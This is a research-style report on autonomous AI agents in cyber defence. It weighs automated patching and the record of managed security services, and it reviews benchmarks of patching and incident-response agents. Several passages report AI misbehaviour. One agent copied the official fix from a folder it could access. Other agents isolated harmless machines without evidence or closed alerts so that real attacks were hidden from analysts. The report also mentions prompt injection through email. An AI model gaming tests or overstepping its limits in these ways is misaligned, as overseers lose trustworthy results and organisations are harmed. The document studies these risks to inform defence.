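Other vendors now promise to deploy patches as well as write them. Tyler Lynch of IBM said in *AI attackers strike in minutes, making safe patching critical* (Knight, 2026) that the company's Concert platform can patch as fast as AI agents find flaws. But he added that for banks, hospitals and governments, "safety is almost more important than patching", because a fix that breaks working code is itself an incident. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether AI-written patches are good enough for this.

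IBM has also worked on reducing the number of urgent patches. In July it added a feature meant to show which flaws an attacker could exploit in a customer's environment. If the feature works, a company could leave many flaws for regular maintenance and have people approve the few urgent fixes. It would then have less reason to let software deploy patches alone than if it treated every flaw as urgent.

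### Project Glasswing

Anthropic selected defenders to receive Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful AI tool, through Project Glasswing. A list of recipients would depend on Anthropic's choices as well as demand, so it couldn't be used to estimate how many companies want such a tool.

Developers who use the model on their own code don't have to give it access to their customers' machines, but finding flaws faster creates work for those customers. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Chainguard's tool Athena confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most of the flaws would let an outsider run commands without logging in. Someone has to fix each flaw, and every organization that uses the project then has to install the fixes. Giving only some companies access to a tool that finds flaws can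 therefore increase the pressure on the others to automate patching.

### Attacks, staff shortages and bundling

Many security leaders say attacks are driving their decisions. OODA Loop's *Navigating the AI Revolution in Cybersecurity* reports that 92% of Darktrace's respondents said AI-powered threats were compelling them to significantly upgrade their defenses. Chainguard's *AI is finding vulnerabilities faster than anyone can patch them* describes a security leader at a Fortune 500 company who was speeding up purchases from Chainguard in direct response to Mythos. This clearly links a threat to a purchase, but it is the seller's account of one unnamed customer. The purchases were also for safer software components, which don't need permission to act on anything.

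The timing suggests that other causes matter too. When Darktrace ran its survey in October and November 2025, 77% of respondents already had generative AI among their security tools, and 67% said they had AI agents. Mythos and the PaperCut campaign came months later, so they can't have prompted those purchases. Earlier attacks could have contributed, because the time to exploit had been falling for years, and so could general fear of AI-driven attacks.

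Security teams also had too few people for the work. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts. Crowley found that practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their top challenge, though only 14% chose it. Crowley also says technology budgets move faster than approvals for new staff. A manager who can get money for software but not for another analyst has a reason to buy an AI agent even if attacks stay the same.

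The reasons respondents gave in Kohgadai's survey fit both explanations. They wanted to respond faster (73%), detect more (71%), do more with the same team (56%) and reduce burnout and turnover (37%). Faster attacks would make a team want to respond faster, but so would a long queue of old alerts. Even where threats do create pressure, companies don't respond only by automating. Poireault reports that in Chainguard's survey, 51% of respondents had dealt with patching problems by moving staff to fixing flaws, and 40% by hiring more security staff.

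A company can also get AI as part of another product. Crowley found that 38% of respondents used vendors' AI products without customizing them. In the SANS survey of AI use, Microsoft Copilot was the most common tool, at 53%. SentinelOne's *The Early Returns of AI* argues that purchases of security platforms and of AI are converging because agents need connected data to work well. SentinelOne has a commercial interest in that view, but it is plausible. If it is right, a company renewing its security platform may get an agent it did not set out to buy.

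Enthusiasm for AI probably explains why companies bought some of the tools they aren't using. A company under urgent pressure from attackers should want to switch on what it has bought, yet 39% of Chainguard's respondents had tools they hadn't rolled out. Enthusiasm would also fit Darktrace's suggestion that vendor hype influences executives, and the finding that executives report above-average adoption of every kind of AI. But attacks could still have been the reason for buying, since many companies may have bought in a hurry and then lacked the staff to install the tools.

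The surveys are good evidence that security leaders feel pressure and can often find money to respond to it. They don't show that attacks are the main reason for adoption, since staff shortages and bundling explain much of it about as well. The evidence is weakest for unsupervised write access, because most companies haven't granted it. In Darktrace's survey, 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its decisions better. In a survey Rapid7 published, 41% of security leaders worried about relying on AI too much.

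Trust in agents may grow with use, even if attacks don't get any faster. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to help with repetitive tickets in a SOC and studied its use for more than a year. The more the analysts shaped the agent's behavior, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. If other teams have the same experience, they may gradually give their agents more access because they are used to working with them. That would be reasonable if the agents had also proved accurate, but people can become comfortable with a tool that still makes serious mistakes.

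Vendors could test the effect of attacks better than another survey could, because they can see their customers' settings. Microsoft has already compared results from customers who used full automation with results from others. It could check whether organizations that ran PaperCut raised their automation levels more after September 1, 2026 than similar organizations without it did. If so, that would be fairly direct evidence that an attack leads companies to stop requiring approval. To find out whether they also granted broader privileges, Microsoft would have to compare the permissions on each agent's account before and after the attack.

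## What earlier managed security and endpoint software did for its users

Organizations faced a similar choice about access long before AI agents existed. Few could afford to watch their own networks day and night, so many paid an outside firm to do it, and many later installed endpoint detection and response (EDR) software that could act by itself. Both gave another company's staff or code deep access to the organization's systems. They are the closest precedent for autonomous defenders, and some evidence now shows how well they worked and how badly they could fail.

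### Who gave outsiders access, and why

*Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?* (Rowe, 2007) used data on 36 organizations. About 53% paid outsiders to install or maintain security hardware and software, and 28% paid them to monitor for attacks. Two-thirds of the small businesses outsourced monitoring, but none of the universities did. Judging by the percentages, the sample probably included only six small businesses, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

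Rowe cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued in 2002 that companies should outsource monitoring but manage their own firewalls, because firewall management was too central to the business to hand over. His distinction is close to the one between read access and write access. More of the organizations in Rowe's paper had outsourced firewall management than monitoring, although some may only have paid for a one-time installation.

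Companies outsourced security partly to save money. A specialist firm spreads the cost of experienced staff over many clients, which helps small businesses most. Companies also wanted cover at night and on weekends. Sophos, which sells managed detection and response (MDR), found that 91% of ransomware attacks started outside weekday business hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m.). Only about 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so the figure suggests that attackers prefer nights and weekends.

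Most organizations kept some of the work in-house. According to TechTarget's *15 benefits of outsourcing your cybersecurity operations*, their own experts typically handle strategy while the provider does lower-level tasks such as monitoring. This division can fail if nobody acts on what the provider finds. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the American retailer Target, whose vendor FireEye apparently detected an attack in 2013 and alerted the company, which took no action. Target lost more than 100 million customer records, and the breach cost it $148 million.

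The Target case is a good argument for letting whoever detects an attack also contain it. But it doesn't show how much authority they need. Permission to isolate a few machines might have been enough, and so might a response to the alert from a manager at Target.

### Faster responses and smaller claims

The main evidence that MDR helps comes from insurance. Dark Reading's *Insurers Use Claims Data to Recommend Cybersecurity Technologies* describes an analysis by the insurer Coalition, which found that businesses using MDR halved their median response time and had fewer and less serious incidents. Coalition gives policyholders a discount for using MDR but none for unmanaged EDR software.

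In the same article, Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that MDR saved the average customer 33 hours per incident on identifying malicious activity, 16 on judging its severity and 16 on finding the cause. These 65 hours are staff time, so they don't measure how much sooner anyone stopped the attacker.

Coalition pays when its customers suffer an attack, so it has good reason to find out which products work, but it also sells MDR through an affiliate. A summary of one of its product overviews on Bitpipe, a library of vendors' papers, attributes a similar claim, a 50% faster mean response, to the vendor Orca Security. The 50% figure may therefore have more than one source, although one version is a median and the other a mean.

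A more striking figure, 97.5% lower claims, comes from a study that Sophos commissioned in late 2024. The research firm Vanson Bourne collected data on 282 insurance claims by 232 organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. Adam's *ROI の定量化*, the Japanese edition of Sophos' article on the study, compares three groups. The first had only endpoint protection, the basic software that blocks malicious programs on each machine. The second also had EDR or XDR, a version of EDR that also uses data from other systems such as email. The third had endpoint protection and an MDR service.

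| Protection when attacked | Organizations | Claims | Median amount claimed | Fully recovered within a week | Predicted recovery from ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection only | 63 | 83 | $3 million | 18% | 40 days |
| EDR or XDR | 109 | 129 | $500,000 | 27% | 55 days |
| MDR | 60 | 70 | $75,000 | 47% | 3 days |

The $75,000 figure is 97.5% lower than $3 million. The study compared the median amounts that organizations claimed, not what insurers paid, although IT-Online described the gap as a difference in average compensation. A median can stay low even if a few customers have enormous losses.

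EDR users claimed much less than organizations with only endpoint protection, but the study's model predicted that they would take the longest to recover from ransomware. Adam suggests that EDR works only as well as the people using it, and that some organizations try to fix things themselves and ask for expert help too late. Coalition's refusal to give a discount for unmanaged EDR fits this explanation. If it's right, much of MDR's benefit comes from having skilled people on duty, and an AI agent would have to match their judgment as well as their availability to produce the same result.

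### Why smaller claims might not mean smaller losses

Every organization in Sophos' analysis had made at least one claim. Selecting organizations this way can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 10 small attacks costing $75,000 each and 5 large ones costing $3 million each. The first group has MDR, notices all 15 attacks and claims for each, so its median claim is $75,000. The second group notices and claims for the 5 large attacks but only 3 of the small ones, so its median claim is $3 million. The MDR users' median claim is 97.5% lower, even though both groups lost the same amount.

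The bias can also make MDR look worse than it is. If a provider stops most small attacks before they cost anything, its clients will claim only for the serious ones, which raises the median claim. An analysis limited to claims can't show which effect is larger.

Buyers of MDR may also differ from other companies in ways that would speed recovery anyway, such as having better backups or more experienced managers. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for industry, size, type of insurance, general level of security and the status of the claim. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and groups of about 60 organizations are small for fine comparisons. Vanson Bourne's page, *The impact of cybersecurity products and services on cyber insurance claims* (2025), lists 400 interviews, all in the United Kingdom, so many respondents may have come from organizations that made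 no claims. Including them could have shown whether MDR made a claim less likely.

The study also left out claims caused by a security vendor's own outage. It covered attacks in the 12 months before late 2024, which included the July 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's software, the largest example here of harm from a defensive tool. The 97.5% figure therefore measures how MDR users fared in attacks and excludes any damage the tools caused.

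A sound comparison would follow all of an insurer's customers, including those with no claims, and record each one's total losses per year from attacks and from faulty security tools. An insurer could offer free MDR to a randomly chosen half of its small customers and compare the two halves, which would remove most of the differences between buyers and non-buyers. The Coalition and Sophos studies don't separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of letting the provider act, so the insurer would also need to randomize whether the provider could isolate machines itself or had to phone the client first.

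### Effort that clients can't observe

A client can rarely tell how hard its provider is working, because attacks sometimes succeed against a careful provider and a careless one may go a year without trouble. Rowe treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to do a job has different interests from the person paying and can hide how much work they do. Here, the provider can save money by working less than it promised.

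A company selling an AI agent pays it no wages, but could save on computing costs by running a cheaper model or having the agent read fewer logs. A client that saw only a list of closed alerts might not notice.

Asking the provider to report its own failures doesn't solve the problem. *Outsourcing Information Security*, a 2014 paper by Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, starts from the fact that finding a breach takes effort, so neither client nor provider can be sure whether one has happened. A provider that handles both prevention and detection has much less incentive to detect breaches, presumably because each one it finds is evidence that its prevention failed. Hiring a second firm for detection reduces that conflict, but creates new ones and loses the advantages of doing the two jobs together. The paper proposes a contract that improves on both arrangements in several ways.

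Autonomous defenders could have the same conflict. When a product both installs patches and reports whether they worked, its vendor is reporting on its own work, so a client might want a separate program to scan for machines that are still vulnerable. That scanner would not need permission to change anything.

Companies that share a provider get benefits they wouldn't get by buying the same amount of protection alone. When the provider sees an attack on one client, it can use what it learns to protect the rest. Rowe points out that companies asked to share attack data directly tend to free ride, but a client can't do this if the provider already monitors its network. Outsiders gain a little too, because a well-protected company is less likely to pass an attack on.

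Rowe expects these outside benefits even when a company spends so little on outsourcing that its own security falls. That seems too optimistic, since a less secure company would be more likely to spread attacks, which could outweigh what the provider learns from it. Like Nagaraj and Lee, Rowe warns that a provider with many clients could become a "honeypot" for attackers.

Even so, the popularity of a security service is weak evidence that it works, because companies might choose a shared provider that offers no better protection. *Sourcing Information Security Operations* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2017) showed that if companies' risks were separate, a company would outsource only when the provider was better than its own staff. When a breach at one company affects others, better quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for outsourcing. For example, if a breach sends customers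 to a rival, companies prefer a provider that keeps their risks separate, so that one can stay safe when the other doesn't. A provider that ties their risks together becomes more attractive if a breach hurts rivals too.

Security rules can add to this concentration of clients. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models providers whose clients' systems become linked through them. In the model, a mandatory security standard makes the provider put more effort into protecting each client, but it also encourages the provider to take on more clients, so a failure would affect more companies.

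### What providers owe when they fail

Contracts that compensate clients for failed protection could give providers a stronger reason to work hard, but the payments are usually small. Hui, Ke and colleagues surveyed the published terms of eight providers. Most returned part of the service fee if protection failed, often only if the client had met its own obligations. Dell SecureWorks paid back one-thirtieth of the monthly charge for several services, and BT paid back at most half. A client paying $9,000 a month would get $300 under Dell SecureWorks' terms and up to $4,500 under BT's, even if the attack cost it $1 million. IBM's premium service was an exception and paid an amount agreed in advance. The survey predates 2019, so the terms may have changed.

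The consulting firm ISG describes a similar limit in *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements*. Under the traditional approach, a provider that misses an attack has only breached its duty to perform the service. The client can claim direct damages up to a fairly low cap, but not consequential losses, which usually include lost business.

Making the provider cover all losses also has a drawback. In the model of Hui and colleagues, protection depends on effort by both sides, and a fully compensated client has little reason to make any. They found that it works better for the provider to pay only if the client's effort reached an agreed level. This requires someone to check the client's effort after a breach. Detailed records of what an AI agent did, what it asked for and what the client refused could make this check easier, provided the agent can't edit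 them.

### SolarWinds: a backdoor in a routine update

Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, monitors networks and manages the devices on them. US federal agencies used it widely, and it needed considerable access to work. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, attributes the attack on SolarWinds to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and dates the first break-in to as early as January 2019.

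SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers reached the company's customers through the automated system that turns its source code into a finished product. They didn't alter the stored source code, although SolarWinds believes they moved files containing some of it. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert their own code into the automated system. They then added a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, to versions of Orion released between March and June 2020, which customers installed as ordinary updates. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020), the attackers could then take control of highly privileged network accounts.

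The security company FireEye discovered the tampering in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private organizations, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. The counts may differ because SolarWinds and the White House defined victims differently.

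Some customers avoided harm because they had never installed the update, so faster patching would have exposed them to the backdoor. Waiting a few weeks wouldn't have protected the customers who did install it, because the backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months after the first infected release. Others had installed the update on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. That restriction protected them completely, although it wasn't introduced in response to this attack.

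House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (January 2022) criticized the government for not finishing its cleanup more than a year after the SolarWinds breach was discovered. GAO found that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SolarWinds paid for outside experts to help customers upgrade Orion, but the agencies and companies seem to have paid much of the remaining cost of investigation and repair.

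Afterward SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to alter all three in the same way. It also restricted its employees' privileges. To monitor its network during the cleanup, it installed CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, so like its customers, it dealt with a security problem by giving another company's product deep access.

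### Kaseya: ransomware through a provider's own tool

Managed service providers used Kaseya's VSA program to install patches, run backups and manage antivirus software on their clients' machines. This meant a provider could run programs on all of those machines from one place. On July 2, 2021, at the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, a group called REvil used VSA to run ransomware on clients' machines.

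According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, the attackers used zero-day flaws to bypass the login on VSA servers and run commands. They then deployed ransomware through VSA's standard functions, without modifying its code. VSA acted as a confused deputy because it carried out commands from attackers that would have been legitimate from an administrator. Cisco Talos (2021) noted that Dutch security researchers had already reported one of the flaws to Kaseya and were still working through the disclosure process with the company when the attack began.

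Kaseya (2021) shut down access to its VSA software within an hour of learning of a possible attack. It counted about 50 breached customers out of more than 35,000, and between 800 and 1,500 compromised businesses among those customers' clients. Dark Reading's *Kaseya releases security patch as companies continue to recover* reports that about 70% of the affected customers were managed service providers. That would be about 35 providers, with an average of 23 to 43 affected clients each. The spread was uneven, since one Dutch provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300 affected clients. Virginia Tech, which used VSA for its own machines, had about 600 encrypted systems.

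Kaseya's customers managed up to a million small businesses, and the attackers reached only a tiny share of them, so the company called the impact "greatly overstated." But CBS News lists dentists' offices, small accounting firms and local restaurants among the kinds of businesses that depended on the tool, and they were unlikely to have security staff who could restore their systems.

The shutdown also affected customers whom the attackers hadn't reached. Kaseya took its cloud servers offline as a precaution, although it found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any cloud customers. It didn't begin restoring them until July 11, when it also released a patch for customers' own servers. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* told clients whose management service was down to go back to patching by hand. Organizations that hand patching to an AI agent would need a similar fallback and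 at least one person who still knows how to patch manually.

The attackers had demanded $70 million for a key to unlock every machine, according to Security Magazine's *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack* (2021). Kaseya obtained a key on July 21, nineteen days after the attack (timeline from ChannelE2E's *Kaseya investigates potential RMM cyberattack*), and said it hadn't paid a ransom. The victims were the first to lose business. Most of the small ones presumably had contracts with their providers but not with Kaseya, which would have made it harder to recover their losses.

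CISA advised clients to keep providers' accounts out of administrator groups, limit them to the systems the provider manages, and disable them when not in use. A provider that installs software on every machine can't follow this advice completely without changing how it works. But it could use a separate account for each client, so that one stolen login wouldn't give an attacker access to all of them.

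### CrowdStrike: a crash without an attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon includes an EDR sensor that runs on each machine. On Windows, the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could observe and block almost anything. An ordinary program that crashes usually just closes, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says that on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a small file with new instructions for detecting attacks as part of regular operations. A checking program had approved the file even though it called for more inputs than the sensor supplied. When the sensor looked for the extra input, it read past the end of its data and crashed. Millions of Windows machines went down, according to The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna firm rebuts vulnerability claims*. SecurityWeek lists the causes as a flaw in the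 sensor's code, a missing test and the mismatch in inputs.

By the evening of July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was almost complete after ten days. But this figure covers only machines, and a business may need longer to clear the orders or appointments it missed.

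The best measurements of harm come from hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found detectable disruptions during the CrowdStrike outage at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that the researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. The researchers measured whether digital services were working, so the figures don't show how many patients were harmed.

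Digital Health Insights gives rough estimates of customers' losses, at $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care. The estimates don't show how much CrowdStrike or insurers later repaid.

CrowdStrike added tests that better reflect how customers use the software. It also began releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and promised customers more control over when they receive them. SecurityWeek reports that the company also promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel. Moving the sensor out of the kernel would do the most to contain a crash, but software in the kernel can more easily detect malware that hides from ordinary programs, and is harder for that malware to switch off.

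### Which precautions would have worked

The three failures had different causes, so a precaution that would have stopped one often does nothing against another.

| Precaution | SolarWinds | Kaseya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install updates late, or on a few machines first | No. The backdoor stayed hidden for months | No. The attackers used the tool directly | Yes. The fault appeared at once |
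| Keep the management server off the internet | Yes | Probably, but providers need some way to reach clients | No. The fault came in the vendor's own update |
| Limit what the software can do | Partly. The attackers would have reached fewer privileged accounts | Partly. An approved list of programs could have blocked the ransomware | Yes, if the sensor had run outside the kernel |

Limiting privileges is the only precaution in the table that would have reduced the harm in all three cases. But it would also have made each tool less useful, because Orion had to manage devices, VSA had to install software, and Falcon had to stop malware that can resist security software. Customers could reasonably have accepted much of this access even if they had known the risks, because the tools also prevented attacks, which nobody can count from the failure reports.

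Autonomous defenders share the features that made these failures so large. They can hold administrator rights on many machines, a few vendors may supply thousands of customers, and a vendor can change a product everywhere within minutes. A fault in a shared AI model could spread the way CrowdStrike's file did, and an attacker who took over a vendor's control server could use its agents the way REvil used VSA. Staged releases, separate accounts and servers with limited internet access should reduce these risks.

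Testing on a few machines would have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's file, because the file contained the same instructions for every machine. Such a test is less helpful for an AI agent, which chooses its actions according to what it finds. The agent could work correctly on the first hundred machines and then delete something important on the next because of an unusual file name or a misleading log entry. Testing a new version on a small group is still worthwhile, but it checks only the situations that arise there. A limit on how many machines the agent may change in an hour would protect against some of the remaining mistakes.

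Attackers may also have an easier way in through an AI agent. The group behind the SolarWinds attack spent more than a year inside the company before its backdoor reached customers, and REvil needed unknown flaws in VSA. If an agent reads email, an attacker can try prompt injection by sending a message, without breaking into the vendor, and could send the same message to every customer of a popular product. SolarWinds' three separate builds would not protect against this, because the attacker would not have changed the agent's software.

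Companies that already use managed detection and response (MDR) may not get a new chance to decide whether to adopt autonomous defenders. In November 2025, Coalition bought Wirespeed, an MDR provider whose software sorts threat detections in milliseconds (Insurance Journal, *Coalition Acquires MDR Provider Wirespeed*, 2025). Coalition's *Why MDR is Failing* now argues that traditional MDR is too slow, citing an attacker who moved beyond the first machine in 47 seconds. That was the fastest case Wirespeed had observed, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a typical attack spreads, and Coalition has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells an automated product. Sophos (2026) advertises that its AI agents cut threat response to 89 seconds.

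If a client already lets its provider isolate machines or disable accounts, the provider may be able to pass those permissions from its analysts to an AI agent without asking again. The client would have approved the access years earlier, expecting a person to use it. To prevent this, the client could require its consent before an agent uses any permission that can change a system. It could also give the agent its own account so that the agent's actions don't appear in the logs under an analyst's name.

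## What controlled tests show about defending agents and their human supervisors

If a provider gives an AI agent an analyst's permissions, its clients need to know how often the agent will be wrong. Controlled tests are a good way to estimate this because the researchers know in advance which flaws are real and which alerts are false. Most of the evidence concerns agents that write patches. Less of it covers agents that respond to attacks, and even less covers the people meant to supervise the agents.

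### The final of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran autonomously for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs, writing most of them by hand so that the language models couldn't have learned the fixes in training. Each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

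Under the scoring that Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a patch earned 3 to 6 points. An input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, earned 1 or 2. A correct verdict on someone else's bug report earned at most 1. Linking related findings could add as many as 7 points if the links were correct, or subtract as many if they were wrong. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of early ones.

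The competition penalized wrong answers surprisingly lightly. A team lost 6% of its points for a challenge if 50% of its submissions were accurate, and 13% if 40% were. Light penalties make sense for a competition meant to encourage experiments, but a company that installed the same patches would suffer much more from the wrong ones.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. A flaw counts as patched if any of the seven systems patched it. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

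DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task means any successful submission, including a verdict on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they patched. A single system might cost less per patched flaw, since the seven teams duplicated much of each other's work. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the cost of human review.

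Accuracy varied a lot between systems. About 84% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, compared with 32% from third-placed Theori, which would have come second without its accuracy penalty. Three of the seven systems also had severe outages, probably caused in two cases by one large program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues include competitors and organizers, who have an interest in making the event look successful, but they are frank about these failures and conclude that stability mattered most. Stability would also matter on a live network, where a security team might not notice that its agent had stopped working.

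### Patches that stop the exploit and are still wrong

Software can quickly check whether a patch stops the known exploit and passes the program's existing tests, but a patch that does both can still be wrong. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language behind many websites. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. With certain mixed types of endpoint, it could treat a non-text value as text and crash.

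PHP's developers corrected the rule that decides whether to treat the endpoints of range() as text. A more cautious patch would leave the rule alone and report an error whenever either endpoint turned out not to be text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP lets programmers combine a number with a number written as text, as in range(9.9, '0'), and the cautious patch makes such calls fail, which would break any website that relied on them.

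Other patches leave the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. One part of mruby packed a function's arguments incorrectly, which made another part read memory it shouldn't. The developers fixed the packing, while an AI agent instead added a check where the program had crashed. The check stopped the known exploit, but the packing mistake could still cause the same kind of bad read elsewhere and silently give wrong results in programs that didn't crash.

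Researchers have measured how common such patches are. Zhang and colleagues had experts read patches that had passed every automatic check. Shen and colleagues tried variations of each exploit and checked whether the patched program gave the same output as a correctly patched copy on harmless inputs. Le and colleagues ran the tests that the software's developers had added with their own fix.

| Study | Agent | Sample | Passed the basic checks | Share of those that passed the stricter check |
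|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code, August 2025 version | Planted flaws from the final | 53 patches | 62% |
| Shen and colleagues, September 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 C/C++ flaws chosen to be hard | 97.2% of flaws | 61% |
| Le and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 112 past bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust | 90.2% of bugs | 67% |

In all three studies, roughly a third or more of the patches that passed the basic check failed the stricter one. In the studies by Shen and colleagues and by Le and colleagues, a patch passed the basic check if it stopped the known exploit from working. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose root cause was not where the program crashed, so their agents would probably do better on typical flaws. Raising the spending limit per flaw from $5 to $25 lifted the best agent's overall success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Better models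 seem to help. Le and colleagues found that 43.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the developers' tests, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.7.

The error rate looks lower for ordinary bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 accepted patches, in which 68 (8%) failed when the auditors ran all the developers' tests. But tests that compared each patch's behavior with that of the official fix flagged 260 as suspicious, most of which had passed the developers' tests. Some of these differences may be harmless.

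People also write incomplete patches. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, assembled 101 known flaws in C/C++ and Java programs and found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of them. Some developers took years to close such a gap, in one case nine and a half. An AI patch that leaves a gap may therefore be no worse than the one a developer would have written.

Scores on old flaws can overstate how well an agent would fix a new one, because a new zero-day has no published fix and the agent would have to work one out. On an older public benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' published ones, which suggests the models had seen the answers in training. In one test by Le and colleagues, the agent ran with administrator rights and had instructions to consult a folder that also held the official fix,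 which it read and copied.

These results are a good reason not to let an agent write patches and install them on important systems without review. They don't apply to an agent that only installs the software maker's own patches, which is all that most organizations need. Le and colleagues also argue that a patch that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong when attackers are already using the exploit. A company might sensibly accept a broken feature for a few days, as long as its staff know that the patch is temporary.

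### Agents that investigate and contain attacks

Agents are fairly good at judging whether an alert is real. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test with 794 cases based on 129 past incident patterns, an agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. Human analysts dismiss about 70% to 80% of false alarms, according to the same paper. The agent did less well at investigating further, finding only 41.9% of the additional evidence that experts had identified in the real attacks.

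Cleaning up after an attack is harder. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 language models disk copies from 10 hacked cloud machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems that security alerts had flagged but struggled to find intrusions that hadn't triggered an alert. No model found and fixed everything on any machine. Human responders might also miss that demanding standard, but an agent that declares a machine clean too early could let the attacker back onto the network.

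In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested whether agents take the right action during a simulated attack that continues while they investigate. An agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts. Four models each faced 40 incidents. The last column below is calculated from Barnes's figures.

| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted |
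|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with better judgment about when to act, but most of its advantage disappears in the last column because it made fewer mistakes mainly by acting in fewer incidents. The agents took 46% to 62% of their containment actions, depending on the model, without first looking up reliable evidence about the target.

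These rates probably differ from what a company would see in practice. The instructions listed all the containment tools with examples of how to use them, which may have encouraged the models to do so. Barnes also didn't test human analysts on the same incidents, and the models date from January 2026 or earlier. Even so, the results are a reason not to give a general-purpose model permission to isolate any machine. A fixed rule could prevent the agent from isolating a server until it had retrieved evidence about that server.

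Agents that close alerts can also hide real attacks from analysts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. A language model could close an alert if it was at least 70% confident that the alert was harmless. It removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it was shown.

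Canale then gave the model less authority. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model, now Gemini 4, could close other alerts only if it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated runs, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded, and it closed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment. In three new runs, it closed four such attacks.

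This improvement came from a simulation with unusually complete records, which Canale describes as a best case. The full system detected about 60% of attacks, but only 17% when the type of attack hadn't been used to tune it. On one set of real sign-in logs, Canale's systems found the simulated attackers' activity only once without raising too many false alarms. A vendor's test on familiar attacks could therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be on a customer's network.

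Extra training didn't reliably help. When Canale trained a small model by rewarding correct verdicts, the model closed more alerts for unfamiliar attacks in all six attempts. In a preliminary experiment by Barnes, a small model trained on the simulation still took a wrong action in 70% of incidents.

### Refusing to help defenders

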